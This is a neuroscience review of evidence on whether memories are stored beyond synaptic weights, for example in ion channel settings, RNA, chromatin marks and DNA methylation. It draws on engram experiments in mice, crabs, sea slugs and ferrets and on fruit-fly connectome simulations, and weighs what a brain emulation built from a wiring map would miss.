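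Alejandre-García and colleagues propose an "iceberg" model, in which many connections are normally too weak to make the receiving neuron fire, like the part of an iceberg below the waterline. If the neuron becomes more excitable, the waterline drops, and connections that were too weak can make it fire without growing stronger.

This fits the first stage of the experiment well, because the pairs' activity became more alike while the connections were temporarily weaker. But after a rest, the current through a connection was 43% larger than at the start, and the voltage response was 86% larger. A 10% rise in resistance can explain little of that. *Engram neurons*, a 2023 review, describes these ensembles as forming without an increase in synaptic plasticity, but that description leaves out the later strengthening.

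The drug terfenadine, which blocks certain potassium channels, brought resistance and firing back to their original levels. But it also reduced firing in unstimulated neurons, so it may have lowered excitability generally instead of undoing the specific change.

### How long the changes last

Most studies that directly compared neurons active during learning with their neighbours found no lasting difference in excitability. *Early changes in the properties of CA3 engram cells* (2025) labelled neurons in the mouse hippocampus that were active as the animals learned to fear a place. Three hours later, these neurons had the same resting voltage, resistance and threshold as the others. They may have been more excitable during learning, with the difference fading within hours. In a study of eyeblink conditioning that the paper cites, however, more than half of the neurons in the same region became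 more excitable within an hour, and the effect declined after several days.

*Threat intensity shapes cortical engram architecture supporting remote memory retrieval* (2026) compared labelled and unlabelled neurons in the mouse prefrontal cortex much later, 6 to 7 days and 28 to 31 days after training with one or three shocks. The two groups were equally excitable at both times. These recordings are strong evidence against a large, lasting change across the whole cell, but they could miss a change confined to one branch.

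Other recent work has found physical changes without showing that memory depends on them. *Axon initial segment dynamics during associative fear learning* (2025) tracked initial segments in the prefrontal cortex of living mice and found that they changed as the animals learned a fear and then unlearned it. *Memory encoding reprograms neuronal transcriptional responses via durable chromatin remodeling* (2026) measured the activity of channel genes when mice recalled a memory. The genes' responses varied 40% less in engram neurons than in other neurons 7 days after learning, and 32% less after 28 days. However, gene activity does not show how many working channels end up in the membrane.

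*Purkinje cell intrinsic activity shapes cerebellar development and function* (2026) reports that mice whose Purkinje cells lacked their intrinsic activity from birth learned movements poorly. These mice also developed fewer inhibitory connections, so their difficulty could come from altered wiring, which makes the result harder to interpret than that of the SK2 experiment.

### Storing a memory or choosing its cells

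In 2017, Heather Titley, Nicolas Brunel and Christian Hansel argued that theories of learning should focus on the whole neuron, not only its synapses. They proposed that synaptic plasticity determines which inputs can drive a neuron, while a cell-wide rise in excitability amplifies the neuron's response and brings it into the engram. The two changes could happen at different times.

Supporters cite experiments in which drugs blocked protein synthesis, which should prevent lasting LTP, but artificially activating engram cells still brought back a memory. Alejandre-García and colleagues also cite evidence that a single Purkinje cell can learn the timing of its inputs without synaptic plasticity.

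Excitability could store some information by marking cells. If a memory involves 100 neurons out of 1,000, there are about 2^464 possible sets of neurons, so specifying the right one takes about 464 bits. This is less than half a bit per neuron, but it might be enough to identify which memory an ensemble belongs to.

However, a single cell-wide setting can't store much detail about several memories at once. Suppose one neuron takes part in memories of a kitchen and a street. Making it more excitable strengthens its response to cues for both. Only differences between its inputs, such as their weights or positions, can make it respond to the cues for one memory and not the other.

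Many researchers therefore see excitability as a way of choosing which cells take part in a memory. *Writing the Engram* (Tarulli, Toscano‐Rivalta and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that neurons are more likely to join an engram if they are more excitable when learning begins. It also reviews evidence that the state of their chromatin, the packaged form of DNA, affects which neurons join. *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* (2026) calls excitability "a recruitment bias rather than a complete memory mechanism". On this view, excitability can return to normal once synapses have stored the memory's content.

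Recall by artificial stimulation doesn't settle the question, because the experimenter chooses which cells to activate. In ordinary recall, signals from a sight or sound have to reach the right cells through synapses. *Distinct spatial distribution of potentiated dendritic spines* (2026) notes that disrupting synaptic plasticity impairs responses to such natural cues.

The two sides agree that synapses carry much of the detail but disagree about whether a memory still needs the altered excitability after it has formed. A direct test would be to return the channels of engram cells to their earlier state after learning, leave the synapses unchanged, and see whether a natural cue still brings back the memory. If it does, an emulation could recall old memories without copying the change in excitability, though it might store new memories in different cells than the original brain would.

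### A hidden trace in the crab's stomach circuit

A small group of neurons in crabs and lobsters produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating sequence of bursts that drives stomach muscles. Researchers can identify these neurons and know their normal output well, so they can test how much they can infer from that output about the channels and synapses that produce it.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They tried five or six strengths for each synapse and five or six versions of each neuron, which differed in their channels. This made

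5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000

circuits. About 20% produced bursts in the right order, and 2.2% also matched recordings from 99 lobsters on all 15 measures of timing. Every combination of neurons could produce a realistic rhythm with suitable synapses. All but one of the synapses could have any strength in the tested range, from zero to the maximum.

Conversely, circuits with identical synapses but different neurons could have silent cells, irregular bursts, bursts in the wrong order or a normal rhythm. A copy with perfect synaptic weights could therefore fail because its channels were wrong. It could also produce a perfect rhythm even if both its weights and its channels were wrong.

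In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether searching a database of models can show how real circuits are built. The simulations show which settings would work, and animals may use only some of them. But in *Repeated applications of high potassium elicit long-term changes in a motor circuit*, Rue, Alonso and Marder (2022) found that real circuits can also differ even when their normal rhythms look the same.

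Rue and colleagues bathed crab circuits in fluid with 2.5 times the normal concentration of potassium. They did this three times, for 20 minutes each time, and returned the circuits to normal fluid for 20 minutes after each exposure. During the first exposure, the neurons typically fell silent, then slowly started firing again. They recovered sooner in later exposures. Yet in normal fluid, the number of bursts per second and of spikes per burst stayed the same throughout.

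The effect lasted at least three hours in all six circuits tested. In three other circuits, the researchers waited six hours before a fourth exposure. The median time to the first spike fell from 8.8 minutes in the first exposure to 3.6, 2.9 and 1.4 minutes in the next three. Twenty minutes in low potassium erased the effect, as did twenty minutes of current that silenced the neuron.

An earlier study by the same group had traced recovery during high potassium to changes within the neurons, not at their synapses. Rue and colleagues did not identify the channels responsible for the lasting trace. High potassium is also a harsh disturbance, so the experiment shows that a neuron can keep a hidden trace of its past, but not that it can store an event as the brain does.

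Any such trace must survive the replacement of the channels. Neurons live for decades but replace their channel proteins within hours, days or weeks, as Alonso, Rue and Marder point out in *Gating of homeostatic regulation of intrinsic excitability produces cryptic long-term storage* (2023). In their model, a neuron adjusts its channels only when its activity strays far enough from a target, so it can return to normal activity with a different mix of channels.

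Mondal, Calabrese and Marder (2026), in *Persistent adaptation through dual-timescale regulation of ion channel properties*, used another model to work out where a trace could be stored. Their simulated neurons slowly changed how many channels they had and quickly changed the voltages at which those channels opened. After three exposures to high potassium, the researchers reset one of these properties and kept the other:

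- With the new channel numbers and the original opening voltages, all 20 neurons recovered almost immediately from the next exposure.
- With the original channel numbers and the new opening voltages, 18 of the 20 recovered slowly again.

In the model, the trace was mainly in the number of channels. Nobody could repeat this test on a living neuron with present methods. To measure its channels, researchers have to isolate each current with drugs and voltage steps, which would probably change the cell or kill it. Counting channel proteins in preserved tissue might avoid this problem, but would not directly show the voltages at which the channels open.

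### Few bits, large effects

An illustrative count shows how little information channel settings might add. Suppose that learning can set a neuron's overall excitability to any of 32 levels, which takes 5 bits, and can do the same separately for each of 100 dendritic branches. The total is

(1 + 100) × 5 = 505 bits

Ten thousand synapses at 4 bits each hold 40,000 bits, so the channel settings would add about 1.3%. With the noise-corrected estimate of 2.3 bits per synapse, they would add 2.2%. If each of ten channel types had a separate 5-bit setting for the cell and for every branch, the channel settings would total 5,050 bits. That is probably too high, because many combinations of channels produce the same response.

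No experiment has shown that learning can set 32 distinct levels, or that it adjusts 100 branches independently. In Alejandre-García and colleagues' slices, stimulation lowered the threshold by 2.7 mV, while thresholds already differed between cells by a few millivolts. Giving every neuron of one type the average threshold would erase both the change from stimulation and the existing differences between cells.

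A neuron's firing threshold can have a large effect even if it stores few bits, because it influences the response to every input, whereas a synaptic weight matters only when a signal arrives at that synapse. Suppose that a neuron's inputs raise its voltage by 20 mV on average, with a standard deviation of 4 mV, and that it needs a rise of 32 mV to fire. If the total follows a bell curve, it is above the threshold 0.13% of the time. Lowering the threshold by 2.7 mV raises this to 1.0%, a more than sevenfold increase, without changing any synaptic weight.

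In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) took 100 versions of the pyloric circuit model and randomly changed either the strengths of all the synapses or the numbers of all the channels. In all 100 versions, the normal rhythm survived changes to synapses better than changes to channels. This may be partly because each circuit had 27 channel values to change but only 7 synaptic ones. The result may not apply to the cortex, where each neuron has thousands of synapses and most neurons do not generate a rhythm of their own.

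Channel settings would take up little storage in an emulation, but its builders could not read them from a wiring map. They could let the emulated neurons adjust their own channels until their activity looked normal, as real neurons seem to do. The crab experiments suggest that this might restore ordinary activity but lose the traces of past conditions, and the error might appear only under a new challenge.

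## Experiments on molecules: memory in RNA, chromatin and proteins

Ion channels probably have too few settings to store a memory in detail. RNA and DNA could hold far more information, and some researchers propose that neurons keep memories in such molecules and use synapses mainly to access them. A single neuron can apparently learn a time interval, which synaptic weights do not easily explain, and editing the marks on one gene can strengthen or weaken a memory. But no known experiment has found a memory's content, such as which place an animal fears, in RNA or on DNA.

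### Why a weight may be a poor way to store a number

The psychologist Randy Gallistel has led recent arguments against purely synaptic memory. According to *Cellular computation and cognition*, a 2023 review, Gallistel argues that memory holds facts about the world, such as distances, amounts and locations, and that associations between events cannot represent them. A rat that always gets food 20 seconds after a tone learns when to expect it, so its brain must keep a record of that interval. *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (2022) adds that memory must carry such facts "in computationally accessible form", so that the brain can calculate with them.

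In the standard account, a synaptic weight is larger the more times two events are paired and the shorter the interval between them. Many pairings at a long interval could leave the same weight as a few at a short one, so the interval cannot be worked out from the weight alone. A molecule could record the interval directly. RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, so each unit can hold 2 bits, and a chain of five has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, enough to record any whole number of milliseconds up to a second. Cells already copy and read RNA sequences, but nobody has found machinery that writes a learned interval into one.

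This objection applies to a single weight, not to a pattern of weights. Suppose a tone makes 100 input neurons fire one after another, 10 milliseconds apart. If learning changes only the synapse from the neuron that fires at 200 milliseconds, the receiving cell will respond at 200 milliseconds the next time the tone plays. The stored number then depends on which synapse changed, not on how much it changed. *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* (2018) replies to Gallistel differently, arguing that molecular changes inside the neuron are part of memory formation but take effect at the synapse.

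### A Purkinje cell that learns an interval

In eyeblink conditioning, an air puff follows a signal after a fixed delay, and a trained animal blinks just before the puff is due. Purkinje cells suppress the blink by firing constantly, and a learned pause in their firing allows the blink.

The usual explanation of the timing relies on a sequence of inputs like the one above. As *Perceiving the passage of time* describes it, the signal sets off changing activity in a very large population of granule cells, and the Purkinje cells get the timing from that activity. Granule cells contact Purkinje cells through long axons called parallel fibres.

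In *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014), Fredrik Johansson and colleagues at Lund University tested whether a Purkinje cell needs this changing input. In ferrets, they replaced the signal with a steady train of electrical pulses, usually 100 per second, applied directly to the parallel fibres. In place of the air puff, they stimulated the climbing fibres, which normally carry information about the puff to Purkinje cells. They repeated the pairing every 15 seconds.

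Johansson's doctoral thesis, *A Purkinje cell Timing Mechanism* (2015), reports results from 23 Purkinje cells. Ten learned a delay of 150 milliseconds, seven learned 200, and six learned 300. Before training, the pulses either had no effect or made the cells fire faster. After training, every cell paused, and the pause was deepest less than 75 milliseconds before the climbing fibre signal was due. Pulse trains lasting 17.5 and 800 milliseconds both triggered a pause at the learned time, so the timing did not depend on the length of the train. One cell, trained first at 200 milliseconds and then at 350, developed a second pause near the end of the new interval.

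Johansson then used drugs to look for the source of the pause. Parallel fibres also excite inhibitory neurons that can silence a Purkinje cell, but the pause persisted when a drug blocked that inhibition. It also persisted when a drug blocked the fast receptors through which parallel fibres excite the cell. The trigger was a slower receptor called mGluR7, and a potassium channel that opens in response to such receptors produced much of the pause. Johansson suggests that training selects, from a stock of regulatory proteins, those that make these reactions take the right length of time.

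Three delays amount to at most log₂3 ≈ 1.6 bits, so the experiment demonstrates an unusual kind of storage but not a large amount. It also shows what a Purkinje cell can do under artificial stimulation, which may not be how animals normally learn to time a blink. *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time* (2026) lists experiments that support timing by granule cells and experiments that support learned pauses in Purkinje cells.

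The stimulation may not have bypassed the network completely. Stimulating an axon sends spikes both ways along it, so some could have travelled back to the granule cells and set off changing activity there. To explain the result, that activity would have had to follow the same course after a very short train as after a long one, which seems unlikely.

The interval may instead be stored at the synapses, but not in their weights. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) models the memory as a set of chemical reactions inside each synapse. If either this model or Johansson is right, two Purkinje cells with the same wiring and weights could pause at different times. An emulation built from a map of weights would then blink at the wrong moment.

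### Lost memories that return in sea slugs

The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its siphon when something touches it. After repeated shocks to the tail, it keeps the siphon in for most of a minute instead of a second or two. Biologists call this change sensitization and trace it partly to stronger synapses between sensory and motor neurons.

In *Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure of its behavioral and synaptic expression*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2014) first studied these synapses in dishes that each held one sensory and one motor neuron. Five pulses of serotonin, the transmitter behind sensitization, nearly doubled the number of swellings through which the sensory neuron contacted the motor neuron. Some dishes then received a reminder pulse followed by anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein production. A day later, these dishes had 124% of their original number of swellings,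 which was not significantly different from the 109% in untrained dishes. Trained dishes without this treatment still had more than 190%.

The treated neurons lost 56% of their original swellings as well as 68% of the new ones, and they also grew others. Even the untrained neurons lost 43% of their original swellings in the first day, although the total barely changed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the cells regulate the total number of contacts, not which ones survive.

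The team then sensitized whole animals with five bouts of shocks and removed the memory with either chelerythrine, which blocks an enzyme that helps to maintain sensitization, or a reminder followed by anisomycin. Finally, they gave three more bouts, too few to sensitize an untrained animal. The table shows how long the siphon stayed in on average.

| Group | After training | After injection | After three more bouts |
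|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, then reminder and anisomycin (11 slugs) | 54 seconds | 5 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Trained, then chelerythrine (9 slugs) | 45 seconds | 4 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Untrained, then a dummy injection (9 slugs) | 1 second | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the full memory may have survived outside the synapses, perhaps as changes in the cell nucleus, or that the drugs may have erased it and left only a "primer" that made relearning easier.

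Another of their experiments shows that such a primer need not contain a memory. Trichostatin A is a drug that stops cells from removing acetyl groups, small chemical tags, from the proteins that package DNA. When untrained slugs received it before three bouts of shocks, they became fully sensitized, keeping the siphon pulled in for 60 seconds, compared with 2 seconds in slugs without the drug. Each group had only four animals. The drug carries no information about earlier shocks, so unusually easy learning does not prove that a memory has survived.

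The experiment also didn't show that all the relevant synapses had returned to normal. The team counted contacts between neurons grown in dishes but measured memory in whole animals, where the reflex involves other neurons too. Synaptic changes elsewhere in the circuit could have persisted despite the drugs.

Other laboratories have replicated part of the work. According to *Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes* (2018), three independent experiments found that a reminder followed by a block on protein production returned synapses to their original strength. *Transcriptional Analysis of Savings Memory Suggests Forgetting is Due to Retrieval Failure* (2020) reports a related effect on behaviour. A week after training, a single reminder restored sensitization that the slugs had apparently forgotten, but it had no lasting effect on untrained slugs.

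*Role of protein synthesis and DNA methylation in the consolidation and maintenance* (Pearce, Cai and colleagues, 2017), from the same laboratory as Chen, found that blocking the enzymes that attach methyl groups to DNA eliminated even an established memory. *Transcriptional Changes Fade Prior to Long-Term Memory for Sensitization* (2026) reports that most of the changes in gene activity that follow learning disappear before the slugs have completely forgotten, so these changes are less likely than DNA methylation to store the memory.

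Chen and colleagues themselves point out a problem with the idea that memories are stored in the nucleus. A mammalian neuron may have thousands of synapses, and a memory may depend on strengthening only a few. If one of those few disappeared, the nucleus would somehow have to direct its regrowth to the right partner neuron. Sensitization avoids this problem because it only requires a general increase in the response.

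### RNA from trained slugs

The same laboratory, led by David Glanzman at the University of California, Los Angeles, later tried to transfer sensitization between animals. In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* (2018), Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues trained slugs with tail shocks on two consecutive days, extracted RNA from their nervous systems and injected it into untrained slugs. A day later, the recipients kept their siphons withdrawn for an average of 38 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for slugs that received RNA from untrained donors. Each group had seven animals.

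In a second experiment, a drug that blocks DNA methylation abolished the effect. Slugs given the drug kept their siphons in for 1.4 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for a group of only three slugs given the RNA and a dummy injection instead.

The team also applied the RNA to neurons in dishes. Sensory neurons treated with RNA from trained slugs fired 57% more spikes in response to a test current, while those treated with RNA from untrained slugs fired 36% fewer. Motor neurons did not become more excitable, which matches what happens when shocks sensitize a slug. Five of 32 synapses became more than 150% stronger, but the average change did not differ significantly from that in untreated cells.

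Bédécarrats and colleagues conclude that RNA can carry essential parts of an engram. However, sensitization is a very simple memory. The RNA might only have made sensory neurons more excitable, as a hormone might, without specifying anything about the shocks. The recipients' behaviour differed only in whether they withdrew for a long or short time, which a single bit can specify. To show that RNA carries a particular memory, researchers could train one group of donors to fear a taste and another to fear a touch. Each recipient would then have to acquire its own donor's fear.

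Earlier claims of memory transfer are also a reason for caution. In the 1960s, several researchers reported transferring memories by injecting RNA into rats or by feeding trained flatworms to untrained ones. Many others failed to replicate the results, and critics suggested that stress or arousal in the donors had caused the effects. The difference between sensory and motor neurons in the 2018 study makes a completely general effect of stress less likely there, but the groups were small, so replication by other laboratories is very important.

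### Memories that light can recover in mice

Drugs that block protein production can also cause amnesia in mice. In 2015, Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined what happens to engram cells in such animals. The main experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers modified mice so that neurons in the dentate gyrus that were active during training would produce a light-sensitive channel.
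2. They gave the mice foot shocks in one chamber, then immediately injected either anisomycin or salt water.
3. A day later, they returned the mice to that chamber. Those given anisomycin froze much less, a sign that they had lost the fear.
4. The next day, they put the mice in a different chamber and shone light on the labelled neurons. Both groups froze, to the same extent.
5. A day after that, they put the mice back in the first chamber. The anisomycin group still showed amnesia.

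Light did not cause freezing if the researchers had labelled cells during a visit without shocks, so the response depended on what had happened in the chamber. The labelled neurons had stronger synapses and more spines than their neighbours in untreated mice, but not in amnesic mice. In both groups, however, engram cells in the dentate gyrus were unusually likely to connect to engram cells in CA3, the next stage of the hippocampus. The researchers proposed that this pattern of connections stores the memory, and that strengthened synapses allow ordinary cues to retrieve it.

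*Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* presents the experiment as one of the most significant challenges to a synapse-centred view of memory. The experiment is much weaker evidence for storage in molecules, because a pattern of connections is itself made of synapses and would show up in a sufficiently detailed wiring map. The researchers also measured strength mainly at the inputs to the dentate gyrus. Learning may have changed weights further along the pathway, and those changes may have survived the drug.

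A follow-up from the same laboratory supports the connection-based explanation. Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017) call an engram "silent" if it responds to light but not to ordinary cues. Blocking the connections from engram cells to the next stage prevented light from bringing back the memory. Increasing the number of spines on the engram cells allowed ordinary cues to bring it back again. The amnesic mice therefore seem to have kept enough of the wiring for recall but lost the synaptic strength that normally gives access to the memory.

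### Editing the marks on one gene

Acetyl groups on histones, the proteins that package DNA into chromatin, loosen the packaging and make nearby genes easier to activate. *Epigenetic Changes and Chromatin Reorganization in Brain Function* (2022) describes how the packaging in mouse engram neurons changes soon after learning, during the following days and at recall. These observations do not show whether the changes store information.

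Two studies from Johannes Gräff's laboratory in Lausanne altered chromatin directly. In 2024, Giulia Santoro, Gräff and colleagues reported that increasing histone acetylation in some neurons of the mouse amygdala, a region involved in fear, made those neurons more excitable and more likely to join an engram. The result does not show what those neurons then store.

Coda, Watt and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression*, epigenetically edited a single gene in engram cells, *Arc*, which regulates changes at synapses. They used a disabled version of the gene-editing protein Cas9, which finds a chosen stretch of DNA but does not cut it. They attached proteins to it that either closed the chromatin around *Arc* or added acetyl groups to that chromatin. The tool was active only in dentate gyrus neurons that had been active around the time of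 learning. Control mice received the same tool, but it was not targeted to *Arc*.

| Edit to *Arc* | Start of editing | Edited and control mice | Freezing, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repressed | Around learning | 9 and 9 | Less |
| Activated, after weak training | Around learning | 11 and 9 | More |
| Activated, without any shock | Around learning | 8 and 9 | No difference |
| Activated | Four days after learning | 10 and 9 | More |
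| Repressed | Four days after learning | 12 and 16 | Less |

The effect was also reversible. In another experiment, the team activated *Arc* after learning, tested the mice, and then gave some of them a protein that stops Cas9 from binding to DNA. Those mice froze less at a second test three days later, while the others froze about as much as before. Coda and colleagues caution that they studied one gene in one brain region, using one task and only male mice.

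The edits show that chromatin can control how strongly an animal expresses a memory, but not that the marks on *Arc* contain the memory. Activating the gene without a shock did not make the mice afraid, so the fear had to come from what they had learned. The same edit would presumably strengthen the memory of any chamber where they had been shocked. Repressing *Arc* also changed the activity of genes involved in inhibitory synapses, so the edits may have altered recall by changing how synapses work.

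If the marks on *Arc* act like a switch, an emulation might still need to copy their effect on each neuron. A model with the switch in the wrong position could recall a memory too weakly even if its weights were right. But one setting per cell would add very little information. The marks would hold content only if different patterns of marks produced different memories, such as fear of one chamber instead of another.

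### How a synapse can outlast its proteins

Critics of synaptic storage also point out that synapses constantly lose and replace their proteins. Abraham and colleagues cite measurements in which most synaptic proteins have half-lives of only 2 to 5 days. If a protein has a half-life of 3 days, about one in a thousand of its original molecules would remain after a month.

A structure can survive this turnover if each new molecule takes the place of an old one. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist John Lisman independently proposed such a mechanism. *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory* (2026) explains that the interactions between molecules could persist while the cell replaces the molecules.

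The best-studied candidate involves PKMζ, an enzyme that helps keep synapses strong after LTP, and KIBRA, a protein that holds PKMζ at those synapses. In 2024, Panayiotis Tsokas, Todd Sacktor, André Fenton and colleagues used drugs to stop the two from binding in mice. The drugs reversed established LTP and disrupted spatial memories, including month-old ones, without measurably changing ordinary synaptic transmission. After a month, the PKMζ molecules present at learning would have been replaced many times.

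PKMζ's role in memory has been controversial because mice that lack the gene for it can still learn and remember normally. Chen and colleagues suggest that a closely related enzyme takes over, and the 2024 experiments support this explanation. The drugs had no effect on memory in mice without PKMζ, so they seem to work by disrupting the PKMζ-KIBRA pair and not by causing general damage. It also means PKMζ is not the only enzyme that can maintain a memory. Amoah, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Generating models for isoform-specific PKM-KIBRA interactions with BIFC, stabilization and AlphaFold 3*, are studying how different enzymes of this family bind to KIBRA.

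Memory also depends on having the right amount of KIBRA. According to *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family* (2026), mice have impaired memory both when they lack the protein and when they produce about 2.5 times too much.

This mechanism is molecular, but it supports the synaptic theory. The proteins are the same at every strengthened synapse, so the memory's content would lie in which synapses have them. An emulation might not need to measure them separately if their number closely follows synapse size. But if two synapses of equal size had different numbers of PKMζ–KIBRA pairs, one could stay strong while the other weakened. The number of pairs would then be a hidden variable, like the slow ones in Benna and Fusi's model.

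### Tens of millions of possible marks

DNA methylation could physically hold a very large memory. One copy of the human genome contains about 28 million sites of the kind that cells most often methylate, and a neuron has two copies. If each site could independently be methylated or not, the neuron could store 56 million bits, or 7 megabytes. That is about 1,200 times the 47,000 bits implied by Bartol and colleagues' estimate for synapses, and about 2,400 times the noise-corrected figure.

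The usable amount would be much smaller, because neighbouring sites usually match and cells of the same type have largely similar patterns, which they acquire during development. Even if learning could control only one site in a thousand, that would leave 56,000 bits, slightly more than the synaptic estimate.

Reading information stored in DNA methylation would be harder than storing it. Methylation mainly influences how active genes are, and humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so very many methylation patterns could have the same effect on the cell. A cell also takes minutes or longer to make a new protein, while a person can recognise a face in well under a second. Any memory stored on DNA would therefore have to affect synapses or ion channels before recall began, or the neuron would need a faster way to read it that nobody has yet found.

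In 2023, the psychologist Samuel Gershman proposed that molecules inside neurons store a model of how hidden causes in the world produce what an animal observes. In his theory, synapses store what the brain needs to quickly infer the likely cause of an observation. For example, a rustle in the grass might come from wind or a predator. The molecular model would store how often each makes such a sound, while the synapses would support a rapid guess about the cause. If the synapses lost their learned strengths, the molecular model might help to restore them.

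Experiments have not yet established the specific role that the theory gives molecules. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that fear conditioning in rats changes the methylation of one gene in the cortex for at least a month, so some methylation marks last long enough to support a memory. A drug experiment by Pearce and colleagues suggests that sensitization in slugs needs continuing methylation. Neither result shows what the marks represent.

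To show that methylation stores content, researchers would have to use a neuron's methylation marks to tell which of several things an animal had learned, then change the memory predictably by rewriting those marks. No known experiment has done either. In April 2026, *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* still described substantial validation of the mechanism as a key challenge for molecular theories of memory. If methylation does store content, an emulation would need methylation data from each neuron, which electron microscope images do not provide.

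## Simulations built from wiring maps: how far connections alone go

Researchers have built brain models from connectomes, which map which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. These models leave out learned channel settings, chemical marks and the sizes of individual synapses. In fruit flies, they often correctly predict which neurons trigger a simple innate behaviour. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, they predict neurons' responses poorly, partly because worm neurons also send signals outside synapses. Nobody has yet shown that a model of either animal can recall something an individual animal learned.

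### A fly brain with identical neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, a map of one adult female fruit fly's brain. They treated each cell as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models that produces spikes. It adds up its inputs, gradually loses their effect, and fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. If v is the voltage and g is the recent synaptic input, then between spikes

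dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here V_rest is the resting voltage, −52 mV. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how quickly the voltage returns to rest, while τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly the input fades. When a neuron fires, g changes 1.8 milliseconds later in every cell it contacts, by

± (number of synapses) × 0.275 mV

with a plus sign for excitatory neurons and a minus sign for inhibitory ones. A cell fires at −45 mV, returns to −52 mV and then ignores its inputs for 2.2 milliseconds. By these equations, one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 mV, so roughly 160 excitatory synapses must act almost at once to make a resting neuron fire.

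The connectome supplied only some of what the model needed:

| Property | Does the map show it? | What the model used |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | Yes | The map |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | Indirectly | A computer's guess at its transmitter from images of its synapses |
| Strength of one synapse | Partly, through its size | One constant for the whole brain |
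| Threshold, time constants and delays | No | The same values for every neuron, from earlier studies |
| Electrical connections between cells | Not in these images | Nothing |
| Signals outside synapses | No | Nothing |
| Rules for learning | No | Nothing |

The team adjusted only one number, the constant of 0.275 mV. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times per second would drive one feeding motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate.

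The model is a demanding test of how well a simulation can work from connections alone, because it includes the number of synapses between two neurons but not their sizes. It therefore uses none of the information that the electron microscopy studies measured in bits per synapse.

### What the fly model got right and wrong

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues activated or silenced neurons in the model, checked whether MN9 fired, and compared the results with experiments on living flies. In many of those experiments, they used light to switch the same types of neuron on or off.

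| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ten cell types known to respond to sugar will respond | 10 of 10 |
| Activating each of these ten will make MN9 fire | 8 of 10 |
| Silencing each of five cell types needed for feeding will clearly weaken MN9's response | 3 of 5 |
| Activating each of 106 cell types will, or will not, lift the proboscis | 101 of 106 |
| Silencing each of 11 cell types will, or will not, weaken the response to water | 9 of 11 |

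Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% were correct. Many were easy, though, because only 14 of the 106 cell types in the large screen made the proboscis lift. Predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 87% of them. The model was right for 95%, and it found 10 of the 14 with one false alarm. On the predictions outside the screen, its accuracy was 84%.

Some of the correct predictions were not obvious. Earlier work had linked one group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, to an attraction to salt. The model predicted that these neurons would instead suppress feeding unless the sugar was concentrated enough, and experiments confirmed both parts. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons contact the same grooming neuron, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, and recordings agreed.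 In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, which a count of direct synapses would not reveal.

To check that the result depended on the fly's actual wiring, the team randomly shuffled the connection weights. Sugar then activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, whereas it did so every time with the real weights. It therefore matters which connections are strong, but the weights may not need to be precise. The model still got 85% of its predictions right when the team made every synapse 30% weaker, and 88% when they made every synapse 30% stronger. Independent errors at each connection might do more harm than these uniform changes, or they might average out.

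Mistaking excitatory connections for inhibitory ones, or the reverse, was more serious. The transmitter glutamate can either excite or inhibit fly neurons, and the model assumed that it always inhibits. When the team assumed instead that it excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false-alarm rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

The model's neurons are silent unless something excites them, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. This may explain why the model missed a cell type called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model also lacks neuropeptides, small protein-like signals that can act beyond the synapse, which may be why it missed Usnea, a cell type that seems to rely on them. Interfering with neuropeptide production in Usnea had the same effect on feeding as silencing the cells.

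Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, and they interpret only broad differences between conditions. Their results support using synapse counts to trace a short path from a sense organ to a muscle, but don't show that the model reproduces a real fly's activity along that path spike by spike.

### One wiring map, several working models

Giving every neuron the same properties is convenient but unrealistic. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tried to infer the missing properties from the circuit's function. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types that help a fly see motion. Each type had its own time constant and resting voltage, and each pair of connected types had its own strength per synapse. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million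 if the wiring had also been unknown.

The team then trained 50 versions of the model to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings from neurons. They compared the ten best versions with the results of 26 experimental studies. Their typical prediction of whether a cell type responds more to light or to dark was correct for all 32 types whose preference is known. These versions also predicted that T4 and T5 cells are the fly's motion detectors.

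Part of this success required training. Versions with the real wiring and connection signs but random values for the 734 numbers still predicted the cells' light and dark preferences well, but they predicted responses to the direction of motion poorly.

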